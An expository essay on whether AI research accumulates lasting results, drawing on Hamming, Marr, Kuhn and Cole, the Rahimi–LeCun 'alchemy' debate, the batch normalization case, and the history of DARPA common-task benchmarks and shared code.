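# Whether AI research builds on lasting foundations

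## What it means for a field to build on its own results

Progress is cumulative when later work can use earlier results without redoing them. A chemist who needs the atomic weight of iron, for example, can look it up instead of measuring it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a research field since 1956, and its researchers still disagree about how much of its progress is cumulative and how much consists of each generation starting again. Most of the evidence now comes from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

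Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, expressed an early version of this worry about computing as a whole in *One Man's View of Computer Science* (Hamming, 1969). It was his lecture for the 1968 Turing Award, the field's main prize. He recalled Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants and said of computing, "Today we stand on each other's feet." Programmers, he said, kept redoing one another's work in trivially different ways. A friend of his called software "ad hoc-ery", and Hamming found the word embarrassingly apt. People had written compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) that were 50,000 words long, and others later rebuilt them in about 5,000.

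Hamming also defined basic research as work on which people later base a lot of their own work. He distinguished it from undirected research, which everyone likes doing and most people like to believe is basic. He accepted that, under this definition, nobody can be certain that a new piece of work is basic. But he thought one could often give fairly accurate odds, and that the odds depend less on the question than on how the researcher attacks it.

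Use by others is a good first criterion, but it leaves out how long the use lasts. In his Turing lecture, Wilkes (1968) recalled a technique called optimum coding. Some early memories kept data circulating in tubes of mercury or on a spinning drum, so the machine had to wait for each item to come round. Programmers could reduce the wait by placing each instruction where it would come round just as the machine needed it. Work on the technique flourished, but Wilkes kept his group at Cambridge out of it because he expected memories that could deliver any item at once. When those arrived, the technique was no longer needed. Edsger Dijkstra made the related point in the *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that the first programmers expected very little of their work to have lasting value, because they knew that their machine was unique and would not last long.

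### Results that never need redoing

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set a much stricter standard than whether a result gets used. In the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (1977) split the solution of any information-processing problem into two parts. The first, which he called the theory of the computation, states what a program has to compute and why. The second is an algorithm, a particular procedure for getting the answer. To produce a proper result in AI by his standard, a researcher has to isolate a problem, formulate a theory of the computation, construct an algorithm that carries it out, and show that the algorithm works.

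Marr's example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Take N measurements of a sound, x(0) to x(N−1). The transform gives the strength of frequency k as

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summing over n from 0 to N−1.

That line defines the right answer for every possible recording but leaves open how to compute it. Working out each sum directly takes about N² multiplications, because there are N frequencies and N terms for each. The Fast Fourier Transform reuses partial sums and needs a number of steps proportional to N log N, so for a million measurements the work falls from a trillion steps to about twenty million. Optical devices can do the same computation in parallel, with light. Marr mentions a still faster algorithm, which Shmuel Winograd published in 1976, and remarks that it added nothing to the understanding of what Fourier analysis is. The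 theory is the same on any hardware, although the choice of procedure depends on what hardware is available.

Marr wrote that once someone has established the theory of a computation, it "never has to be done again", and that in this respect a result in AI is like a result in mathematics. He cared about this property, and he called a result that has it a Type 1 theory.

Applying the criterion takes some judgement. "Take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess, but nobody would accept it as a theory of how to play. Exhaustive search through every line of play would solve chess in principle, but it isn't the interesting theory either. Marr compares this judgement to the one mathematicians make when they decide whether a result is a substantial new theorem, and he is content to leave its basis unspecified.

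Some problems may have no Type 1 theory. Marr called the alternative a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". His candidate was protein folding, where a large number of forces act on a long chain of amino acids moving in a fluid. Only a few of the interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and most of the interactions matter at some point in the process. Any interaction that a simplified theory leaves out will therefore be crucial at some stage. The most promising work Marr knew of used brute force, modeling the amino acids and the forces in detail and running the simulation until the chain settled.

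Marr held that a Type 2 result is interesting only if it works, since working might be its only virtue. He thought most AI programs of his day were large, had little theory behind them, and performed too poorly to impress anyone, so their lasting contribution was "negligible".

A researcher can never be quite sure whether a problem has a clean theory. Failing to find one does not show that none exists, because the few decisions that would reveal it may be buried under the small administrative choices that any working program requires. Marr thought the opposite mistake was just as real, since a neat theory can predict well most of the time and still be the wrong kind of explanation. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had proposed an elegant rule that people can tell two textured regions apart only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. Julesz then found patterns that differ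 in those statistics and that people still cannot tell apart. Marr proposed instead a messy collection of grouping processes with seemingly arbitrary preferences, which he thought might be closer to the truth.

Marr's own history suggests that the judgment of Type 2 work is a little too harsh. He says that MACSYMA, a successful algebra program, had roots in earlier exploratory programs such as James Slagle's program for symbolic integration, which he did not count as a real result of either type. He also says the field learned from its early failures that the first twenty obvious ideas about intelligence were too simple or wrong. So a program can contribute to later work even when it contains no theory and does not perform well. Marr also describes the two types as ends of a spectrum, with most real problems mixing the two.

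### How engineers train and score a neural network

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, so it matters where they fall on Marr's spectrum. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe them in *Deep Learning for AI* as networks of relatively simple neurons that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Each strength is a number called a weight.

Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs in photographs. The network receives a photograph as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each dot. Every artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule, often replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives two numbers, which engineers read as the probabilities of "cat" and "dog".

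At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. A formula known as the loss measures how far each answer is from the correct label. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

It repeats this over many examples until the answers stop improving. A language model begins training the same way, by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

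Before training starts, researchers choose the network's architecture, meaning which computations it performs and in what order. They also choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate above. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run the model, and it accounts for much of the cost.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers keep some data, called the test set, out of training and use it only for scoring. If the network labels 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, its score is 95%. A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and a score for ranking competing systems. The baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. The same network trained twice from different random starts ends up with different weights and usually slightly different scores, so a small lead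 over the baseline may be due to chance.

In Marr's terms, the outcome looks like a mixture. The training rule fits on one line and has an obvious rationale, which puts it near Type 1. The trained network often has billions of weights, and in general nobody can describe what they jointly do in a form much shorter than the weights themselves. This makes it very close to Marr's protein example. Marr also held that one has to know what an algorithm should do before one can devise it. Training avoids this requirement because engineers supply examples and a loss, and nobody designs the resulting procedure.

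Marr's scheme therefore fits neural networks imperfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which applies his later and fuller framework to language models, notes that neural networks blur the boundary between an algorithm and the machinery that runs it. Still, Marr left room for such systems. He disagreed with the linguists of his day and suggested that English grammar might have only a Type 2 theory, with conventions that happen to work instead of deep principles. If he was right, it is not a flaw in a language model that it came without a theory of syntax.

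### Paradigms, and what a revolution throws away

Marr treats one result at a time, whereas Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, asked what has to be true of a whole community before its results can accumulate. His answer in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is that the community needs a paradigm, a concrete achievement that it accepts for a time as its model of how to pose and solve problems. Newton's *Opticks* and Franklin's work on electricity are examples. A paradigm must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Kuhn calls research under a paradigm normal science. It is cumulative because scientists pick problems they can expect to solve with tools close to the ones they already have.

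Before a field has a paradigm, it looks much like computing as Hamming described it. No two schools of optics before Newton agreed on what light was, so each writer, in Kuhn's words, "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". Researchers studying electricity in the early eighteenth century mostly read one another's work, but they still had almost as many theories as there were important experimenters. Their results began to build on one another only with Franklin's theory, because it accounted for nearly all the known effects about equally well and helped researchers see which experiments were worth doing. Kuhn says that the earlier schools of optics were doing science and that Newton drew on their work, but they lacked a common body of belief that any of them could take for granted.

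Kuhn also argues that a paradigm does not guarantee lasting results, because a community may replace it when anomalies build up, and the replacement does not keep everything. Chemists in the eighteenth century held that metals were compounds of various earths with phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies gave off. This explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, since all metals, on this view, contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston and lost the explanation. Chemists adjusted their standards accordingly, and for much of the nineteenth century nobody faulted a chemical theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Quantum mechanics later revived the question, and chemists now explain with great success why substances have the colours they do and why some are solid and others liquid.

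Philosophers call this Kuhn-loss, and how much is lost matters for any argument about AI. Kuhn argued that scientists will not adopt a new paradigm unless it promises to keep a large part of the old one's ability to solve problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he later wrote that a new theory has to keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems but may lose some of the power to explain. Rudwick, in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, objects that normal science was often more innovative than Kuhn's model allows and revolutionary science much less disruptive. He would keep the original, modest notion of a paradigm as a piece of research that others can imitate, and put much less emphasis on the incompatibility between paradigms.

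Kuhn also gives a reason to distrust scientists' accounts of their own field's progress. He argues that the winners of a scientific revolution write the next textbooks, which present the past as leading straight to the present, and that scientists are "peculiarly blind" to what was lost. If he is right, a researcher's sense that the field is building steadily on its past is weak evidence that it is, and one has to check what later work uses.

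### Core and frontier

In *What's Wrong with Sociology?*, the sociologist Stephen Cole divides the knowledge of any field into a core and a research frontier. The core is the small set of theories, methods and model examples that nearly everyone in the field accepts as both true and important. In physics, it includes quantum mechanics. The frontier is all new work. Most of it goes unread, the field discards most of the rest as wrong, and a tiny share enters the core. By Cole's definition, a field is making progress if it has a core and keeps adding to it.

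Textbooks give a rough measure of how much settled knowledge a field has. Cole reports that an introductory physics text has about 100 references, most of them to old work, and that its material is almost the same as it was twenty years before. Sociology texts usually have more than 800 references, overwhelmingly to recent work, and overlap less with one another. They describe the frontier of research because the field has hardly any core of settled knowledge. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made a similar complaint about psychology in 1973.

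Cole found that reviewers of grant proposals and manuscripts disagree about as often in the natural sciences as in the social sciences. Even physics has a noisy frontier full of papers that lead nowhere, so a similar frontier in AI is not a sign that anything is wrong. A field's core can also change quickly without the field having failed. Geologists quickly gave up fixed continents for plate tectonics, and Cole counts quick displacement that everyone agrees on as possible evidence of progress.

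He also says that one reason some fields struggle to form a core is that their subject matter keeps changing. The structure of the atom is the same everywhere and, as far as anyone knows, always has been, while societies often change faster than sociologists can describe them. Machine learning falls between the two. The mathematics of training does not change, but the trained models are products, and a careful study of one may describe something that nobody uses two years later.

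Cole and Marr treat usefulness differently, and a fair amount of the disagreement about AI stems from this difference. Marr will accept a program without a theory if it performs well enough. Cole's definition excludes practical value, so a vaccine is not necessarily a greater scientific advance than an insight into the immune system with no foreseeable application. A very capable language model can therefore be a result in its own right by Marr's standard, while by Cole's it counts only for what it added to what researchers agree is true and important, which might not be much.

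### Four things that can accumulate

It helps to say what is piling up, because a field can gather one kind of thing while it makes no headway with another.

The first kind of result is a theory, which in Marr's sense is an account of what a system computes and why. Theories last longest when they are right, but they are also what a scientific revolution is most likely to discard.

Measured regularities are patterns that hold across many observations, whether or not anyone can explain them. The main example in machine learning is the scaling law, an empirical formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. In its simplest form, each doubling of compute cuts the error by the same fraction. On Kuhn's later view, quantitative results of this kind should hold up fairly well when theories change. But a regularity can hold in many cases and then fail in the next, as Julesz's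 rule about texture did.

Techniques are ways of doing something, such as the Fast Fourier Transform or gradient descent. They are easy to pass on because people can use them without accepting any theory. But they depend on circumstances. Optimum coding, for example, fell out of use when the type of memory it was designed for did.

Artefacts are code, datasets and trained models. People can build on an artefact without understanding how it works, which is both a strength and a weakness. Hamming describes a colleague who wanted to run a long program from outside on the local machine. The colleague first had to find all the program's input and output statements and library calls, so he wrote a small program to search for them. Reusing an artefact saves a lot of work, but only as long as somebody keeps it running on current machines.

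In a broad sense, a foundation is any result, method, tool or theory on which much later work depends. Hamming's definition of basic research covers all four, since it requires only that later work depend on them. Marr's standard of permanence fits theories best. Cole's core can include theories and methods, but hardly a trained model that its maker will withdraw within a year.

### Five tests

Between them these writers supply five questions to put to any result in AI that looks like a foundation.

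1. Does it survive retesting? Cole's core contains what a community believes, and communities have believed in phlogiston. Somebody has to repeat the work, which is what researchers mean by replication. Cole cites research by Harry Collins suggesting that natural scientists replicate one another much less often than philosophers have supposed, so a shortage of replications does not set AI apart. What counts is how results fare when someone does check.

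2. Does it combine with other results? This is Hamming's question about building on top of other people's work. Marr wanted a system to be roughly modular, so that one can add a new part without disturbing the rest. If two changes to a network each remove one percentage point of error and the pair together removes two, they combine. If the pair removes one, the second researcher has found another route to the first one's gain.

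3. Does it predict new cases? Kuhn points out that one can protect any theory from refutation by restricting it to what people have already observed, and that a theory under such protection is no use for guiding research. A foundation has to bear weight in places where nobody has yet stood on it. For machine learning that usually means a larger model, a different dataset or a task that the original researchers did not try.

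4. Does it outlast a change of method? The theory of the Fourier transform is indifferent to whether a chip or a lens does the work. Optimum coding did not survive one change of hardware. Many cases will fall in between, as chemistry did under Lavoisier, when an explanation disappeared while much of the concrete problem-solving carried on.

5. Does it remain accessible? Kuhn observes that a physics student has no need to read Newton or Einstein, since a textbook gives their results more briefly and more precisely. Hamming, who foresaw a "veritable blizzard of papers", thought that a careful survey article would often do more for the field than another new result. A finding that nobody can locate, or a model that its owner will not release, gives later researchers nothing to build on, however good it is.

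The tests do not all suit every kind of result. A dataset makes no predictions, so the third test hardly applies to it, and whether others can build on it depends almost entirely on the fifth, access. A theory is seldom hard to access once it is in the textbooks, and the hard question is whether it holds for a case that nobody had in mind when it was written down. Techniques mostly risk failing the second and fourth tests.

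## The view that AI research lacks foundations

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, for an older paper that had proved to be of lasting value. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, a news account of the dispute that followed, he granted that alchemy partly worked, because alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi did not want healthcare and public debate to rely on knowledge of that kind.

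Critics say that machine learning methods work without anyone knowing why, or knowing when they will stop working. Rahimi and Recht gave examples in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a blog post published the week after their talk on the subject. Training can end at a very different solution if the computer adds up the same numbers in another order. Practitioners also adjust a network's architecture until the usual optimizer (the program that changes the weights to reduce the error) can train it. If someone then swaps in an optimizer that reduces the training error faster, the error on the test set can go up. Engineers often can't improve the optimizer and the network separately, because people have tuned each to suit the other. Rahimi and Recht also withdrew one example from the talk, after a colleague traced the failure to an ordinary software bug in which a rounding change turned a setting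 of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero.

An obvious objection is that many respected fields also lack a full theory. In a philosophical paper, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that nobody calls medicine or neuroscience alchemy, although both work with incomplete accounts of their mechanisms. But he thinks deep learning is worse off in two ways. Scientists in a mature field can usually tell which level a question belongs to, such as the molecule or the cell, whereas odd behavior in a network may come from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure, the data, or some mixture of these. The features a network learns also mostly don't match anything people have a name for.

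Nguyen adds that researchers have no generally reliable way to tell in advance when an input differs too much from the training data for the network to handle. This gap seems more serious than the missing explanations, because engineers can use a material that nobody can explain if they have tables of the loads at which it breaks.

### Four faults in published papers

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt look for the source of the trouble in how researchers write papers. They describe four common faults and take several examples from their own work.

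Researchers present speculation as explanation. They state a hunch about why a method works as confidently as their measurements, and later authors cite the hunch as established.

Researchers also fail to find out which change caused a gain. A paper may propose five changes at once and report a better score. An ablation study removes the changes one at a time to see what each contributes. Without one, everybody who builds on the paper may copy all five changes when only one produced the gain. Sometimes the gain comes entirely from better hyperparameters.

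Lipton and Steinhardt call the third fault mathiness, meaning mathematics that impresses readers without supporting the claim. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers like them. The paper that introduced Adam, a very successful optimizer, contained a theorem about convex problems, roughly those whose loss has a single valley. But the paper was mainly about neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam still worked just as well, so its success can't have depended on the theorem.

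The last fault is misuse of language. "Reading comprehension" once named a grand challenge of AI but came to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that a field can hide a lack of progress by giving an easier problem the name of an unsolved one.

Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples, so their essay shows that these faults exist in good papers but not how common they are. They admit that their claim that the faults were becoming more common is speculation. They also give a good counterexample. The 2012 paper that began the deep learning boom, on classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection, combined several techniques without ablations, and some of the techniques later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the extra experiments might not have been worth waiting for. They also note that Drew McDermott accused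 AI researchers of similar habits in 1976. That may mean that researchers never learn, or that the field can make a lot of progress in spite of these habits.

### Batch normalization: a technique that outlived its explanation

Rahimi's speech singled out batch normalization, and it is the best case for seeing what the charge amounts to. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it as an extra step inside a network. Training programs usually process examples in small groups, or batches. For each neuron, batch normalization takes the values that the neuron produces across the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

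x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), followed by y = γx̂ + β

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. If a neuron outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four photographs, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.24, and the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Outputs of 200, 400, 600 and 800 would give the same normalized values.

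With batch normalization, a leading image classifier of the time reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Each layer of a network learns from the output of earlier layers, which keep changing during training, so it has to keep readjusting as the distribution of its inputs shifts. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it.

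The explanation is appealing, and other researchers repeated it as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a later paper that calls the problem "well-known". They also point out that the original paper never specified how to measure the shift, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization works by keeping the inputs to a network's layers stable. They trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small pictures: one without normalization, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched every neuron's values by amounts that changed at each training step. If stable inputs were the reason for the method's success, the noise should have ruined it. But the noisy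 network trained almost as well as the one with plain batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized network, even though its inputs were less stable than the unnormalized network's. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second definition of the shift, since a defender could answer that the mean and variance of the inputs are the wrong thing to measure. This definition is closer to the idea of a layer having to readjust. They computed the slope of the loss for one layer's weights, let all the earlier layers take their training step, and computed the slope again. The shift is the size of the difference between the two slopes. Batch normalization often increased it. A simplified 25-layer network had almost no shift without batch normalization. Adding it made the two slopes nearly uncorrelated, but the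 network still trained far better.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalization helps by making the loss smoother. Gradient descent chooses each step from the slope at the current point, so a step is reliable only if the slope doesn't change suddenly along it. With batch normalization, the slope stayed much closer to its starting value along the step, by a factor of nearly a hundred early in training, so training could safely use larger steps. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, adding one such layer has a smoothing effect. Some other ways of normalizing worked about as well, although they made the input distributions shift more than in a network with no normalization. Anyone who had designed networks by the 2015 explanation, that batch normalization works by reducing these shifts, would have rejected those methods.

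The experiments mainly cover one kind of image network and one dataset, though preliminary runs on others agreed. They are enough to refute the explanation in the form most people believed, but *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) raises the possibility that part of the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gives a counterexample to a subsidiary result of Santurkar and colleagues, that the method gives training a better starting point, but does not affect the smoothness argument. *Machine Learning*, a text from December 2025, still introduces the technique through internal covariate shift.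 Nobody had found that normalization layers can let distant parts of an image exchange information inside a network until *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025).

Researchers therefore built on the technique without building on the explanation for it. By 2018 most deep learning models used batch normalization by default. Other researchers developed related methods, such as layer normalization, which average over different sets of numbers and so avoid its poor performance on small batches. IEEE's *Batch normalization* describes it as still standard in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. In July 2025 ICML, another of the main conferences, gave the original paper its own Test of Time award. The award talk, ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), was aptly subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected".

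Recent work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, counts somewhat against the charge that AI research is alchemy. Researchers had long thought normalization layers were close to indispensable. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) observes that layer normalization in these networks maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. It replaces the layer with such a curve, tanh(αx), where the network learns α and doesn't need to compute averages, and performance stayed the same or improved. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) studies which properties of the curve matter and reports a large search for a better one, which outperformed both tanh(αx) and the normalization layers. This is cumulative progress, since the second paper improved on a component that came from the first paper's observation, and it didn't require a full theory.

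### Ideas instead of scores

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) puts more of the blame than earlier critics did on what the field rewards. In *Position*, an ICML paper, he argues that the unit of value in machine learning should be the idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves, along with a statement of where it applies. He says most research now either chases benchmark scores, which leave the mechanism obscure, or proves theorems about idealized networks, and those theorems seldom predict anything measurable in a real model. He also complains of "non-cumulative findings". Researchers run many ablations and robustness checks without a hypothesis, and later studies can neither easily reuse the results nor contradict them.

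He proposes instead that researchers first state an idea, then derive a signature (a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right), and then design an experiment to look for it. One of his examples is mixup, which trains a network on blends of training examples, such as 70% of a cat photograph and 30% of a dog photograph, with the labels blended in the same proportions. The idea is that this makes the network behave almost linearly between examples. If so, its output should move in a roughly straight line as one photograph fades into the other, which researchers can check on real networks.

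Batch normalization fits the scheme well. If the 2015 explanation had come with a signature, the signature would have been that unstable inputs hurt training. A small network and a standard dataset were enough to show that unstable inputs don't always do so. This also supports Diaz-Rodriguez's claim that researchers without large budgets could do important work if reviewers stopped treating size and complexity as signs of depth.

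One weakness of the proposal is that Diaz-Rodriguez asks only that a signature appear on average, with some exceptions, and a researcher fond of an idea can usually find such a pattern somewhere. He answers this objection with negative controls, cases where the idea predicts no effect. These help if researchers choose them before seeing the results. His evidence that the whole field would accumulate knowledge faster is thin, mainly three well-known successes and a hypothetical study.

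### No agreed concept of intelligence

Nguyen's paper makes a more philosophical argument about the goal of the field. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name did not define intelligence. Researchers then used particular abilities, such as reasoning or using language, as stand-ins for it, and each research program judged progress by its own standards. When a system succeeded at a task, people often stopped treating that task as a sign of intelligence. Nguyen holds that a science needs its central concepts to determine what it must explain and what counts as evidence. Without a clear enough concept of intelligence, evaluation splits into separate tasks and programs, which undermines "the possibility of cumulative progress".

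Nguyen illustrates the confusion with verdicts on recent language models. A team that studied GPT-4 in 2023 thought one could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said that current systems were not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks more experiments would not have settled the disagreement, because the team was judging breadth of performance and LeCun was judging reasoning and planning.

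The argument weakens sweeping claims about how far AI has come, but it does much less to show that particular results don't accumulate. Nobody needs a definition of intelligence to see that a network reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps, and biologists have learned a great deal without agreeing on a definition of life. On Kuhn's account, a community needs a shared example of good research to build on its own work, rather than a shared definition. Nguyen doubts that a universal definition is possible and proposes a list of features instead. He also allows that researchers might reach general intelligence by agreeing on measurable tests for it, without a full theory.

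### LeCun's reply

LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, answered Rahimi the day after the speech. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. LeCun argued that Rahimi had described engineering, and that in the history of technology, working devices such as the steam engine and the airplane have almost always come before the theory. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

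LeCun also thought the charge was dangerous. He blamed this attitude for the field's decision to drop neural networks for more than ten years. The networks often worked well, but their training wasn't guaranteed to converge, so researchers turned to methods they could prove things about. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

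That history is a real argument against making theory a condition of entry, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed doing so. They used "rigor" to mean mainly better experiments, of the kind physicists run to explain a complicated system, and they asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the field. He said the problem was one of teaching, because newcomers see entire working models and have no small, tested building blocks to learn from. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, likewise concluded that LeCun was arguing against points Rahimi had not made.

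LeCun agrees that theory has not caught up with practice and writes that "we need better understanding of our methods." He disagrees about how bad this is and what to do about it. In a later exchange with Rahimi, which Synced reports, LeCun suggested that simple theorems specific to neural networks may not exist, just as no general formula gives the motion of three bodies under gravity. If he is right, networks are close to what Marr called a Type 2 problem, and part of what Rahimi asked for is impossible. The simple experiments Rahimi requested would still be possible, and the noise test on batch normalization shows how much they can settle without a theorem.

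LeCun has also described the present state of AI as an adolescence that many sciences go through. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* develops this idea and notes that historians now regard alchemy as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry. This makes comparing AI to alchemy less harsh, but the comparison still holds. Chemists kept many of the alchemists' techniques and discarded their theories, and roughly the same thing happened with batch normalization.

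The engineering defense is weakest on when a method will fail. Engineers in older fields usually know the limits within which a design is safe, while developers of neural networks mostly find them by testing, which covers only the cases someone thought to include. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a reply to LeCun by a teacher of cryptography, likens alchemy to the state of cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key methods gave it a theory. Code designers then also had methods that worked until an opponent tried something they had not tested.

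## The view that shared tests and shared code are foundation enough

Some researchers think machine learning already has its foundation in the shared data, programs and scores that people use to compare methods. With these, a field can settle disputes and reuse results before anyone has a theory of why the methods work. Much of the case for this view is historical, because AI largely lacked these shared resources for its first thirty years.

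In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct that history from archives, 45 long interviews and about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues. They describe an early field with many ideas and no way to choose among them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate how people solve problems. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason in formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many small modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. These researchers disagreed on whether a good theory had to resemble the brain, resemble the mind, or be mathematically exact. McCarthy admitted that the schools "tend to have these separate empires".

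Computers were also too weak to test the theories seriously. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and success on these rarely carried over to harder problems. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher, called the expectation that it would carry over "the fallacy of the first step".

Most of the money for the work came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, whose early policy was to fund people instead of projects. Its program managers in the 1980s couldn't judge the work either, according to a history that DARPA itself commissioned. They lacked the expertise, so they went by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations.

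### Pierce's letter and DARPA's contests

John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He thought the field attracted money the way schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea do. He also complained of "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers", as Campolo recounts in *State-of-the-Art* (2025). Pierce wanted research that yields "simple, clear, sure knowledge". His criticism largely ended funding for speech recognition until the mid-1980s, apart from one more attempt between 1972 and 1975.

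In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget, proposed a way to fund speech recognition that would answer Pierce. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings that were new to their programs. Whoever got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, another program manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recorded examples how likely different sequences of sounds and words are. BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model won easily.

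Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists with a theory of language had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Everyone accepted that counting correct words was a crude measure, since it ignores meaning and counts trivial and important words equally. But it settled the dispute between the two approaches, which years of argument had not.

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent years explaining the method and its importance. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, he defines a common task as a formal numerical measure and a shared body of training data, with an open competition to compare approaches. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech researcher, Liberman ranks Jelinek's part in spreading competitive evaluation above all his technical work. The contests also created communities, which *Language resources, intelligence,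 and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes as groups in different organizations and countries working on the same tasks with frequent shared evaluations.

Researchers resented the grading at first, and one of Liberman's colleagues compared it to being back in first grade. Then they began testing their own systems as often as they could. Liberman described the cycle of training and testing as an "addictive" gambling game.

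Koch and Peterson conclude that AI research made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, researchers gave up their autonomy. DARPA chose the problems, divided them into measurable tasks, invited companies to compete with universities, and rewarded the winners with money. Their conclusion goes against the belief, common since the Second World War, that science advances best when scientists set their own agenda.

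The history shows convincingly that contests ended arguments that nothing else had. The "largely because" claim is harder to establish, since computers also became far faster in the same decades and collections of digital text and speech grew enormously. According to a summary by AAAI, the main American AI association, Liberman and Wayne credit DARPA's successes to strong multiyear funding, growing data and rising computing power as well as to common tasks. Koch and Peterson's count of papers starts in 1993, after the change, so they rely on interviews and archives to compare the periods before and after it.

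### What Donoho adds: code that anyone can run

Other people can build on the result of a contest only if they can get hold of it. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, makes this central to his explanation of why AI has recently advanced so quickly. He thinks the field's real strength is "frictionless reproducibility", which has three ingredients: researchers share their data, share code that others can run again exactly as it ran the first time, and compete on a defined task with a public ranking.

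When all three are in place, a researcher can download the data and program for a new result and start the experiment within minutes. The researcher then changes something, checks the score, and posts the new version for others to modify. In the older practice, researchers published a description and some of their code. Readers who tried to repeat the work kept finding steps nobody had written down. If they got a different answer, they couldn't tell whose mistake it was, and Donoho says experienced researchers came to distrust almost everyone's results but their own.

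Donoho also asks what happens when one ingredient is missing. With data and code but no task, people can rerun an analysis, but they have no common score to improve. Where patient records are private, clinical researchers can share a task and an algorithm, but outsiders have no data to run it on. Donoho's example of missing code is the million-dollar Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which ended in 2009. Everyone could see the scores, but the other teams couldn't start from the winner's program.

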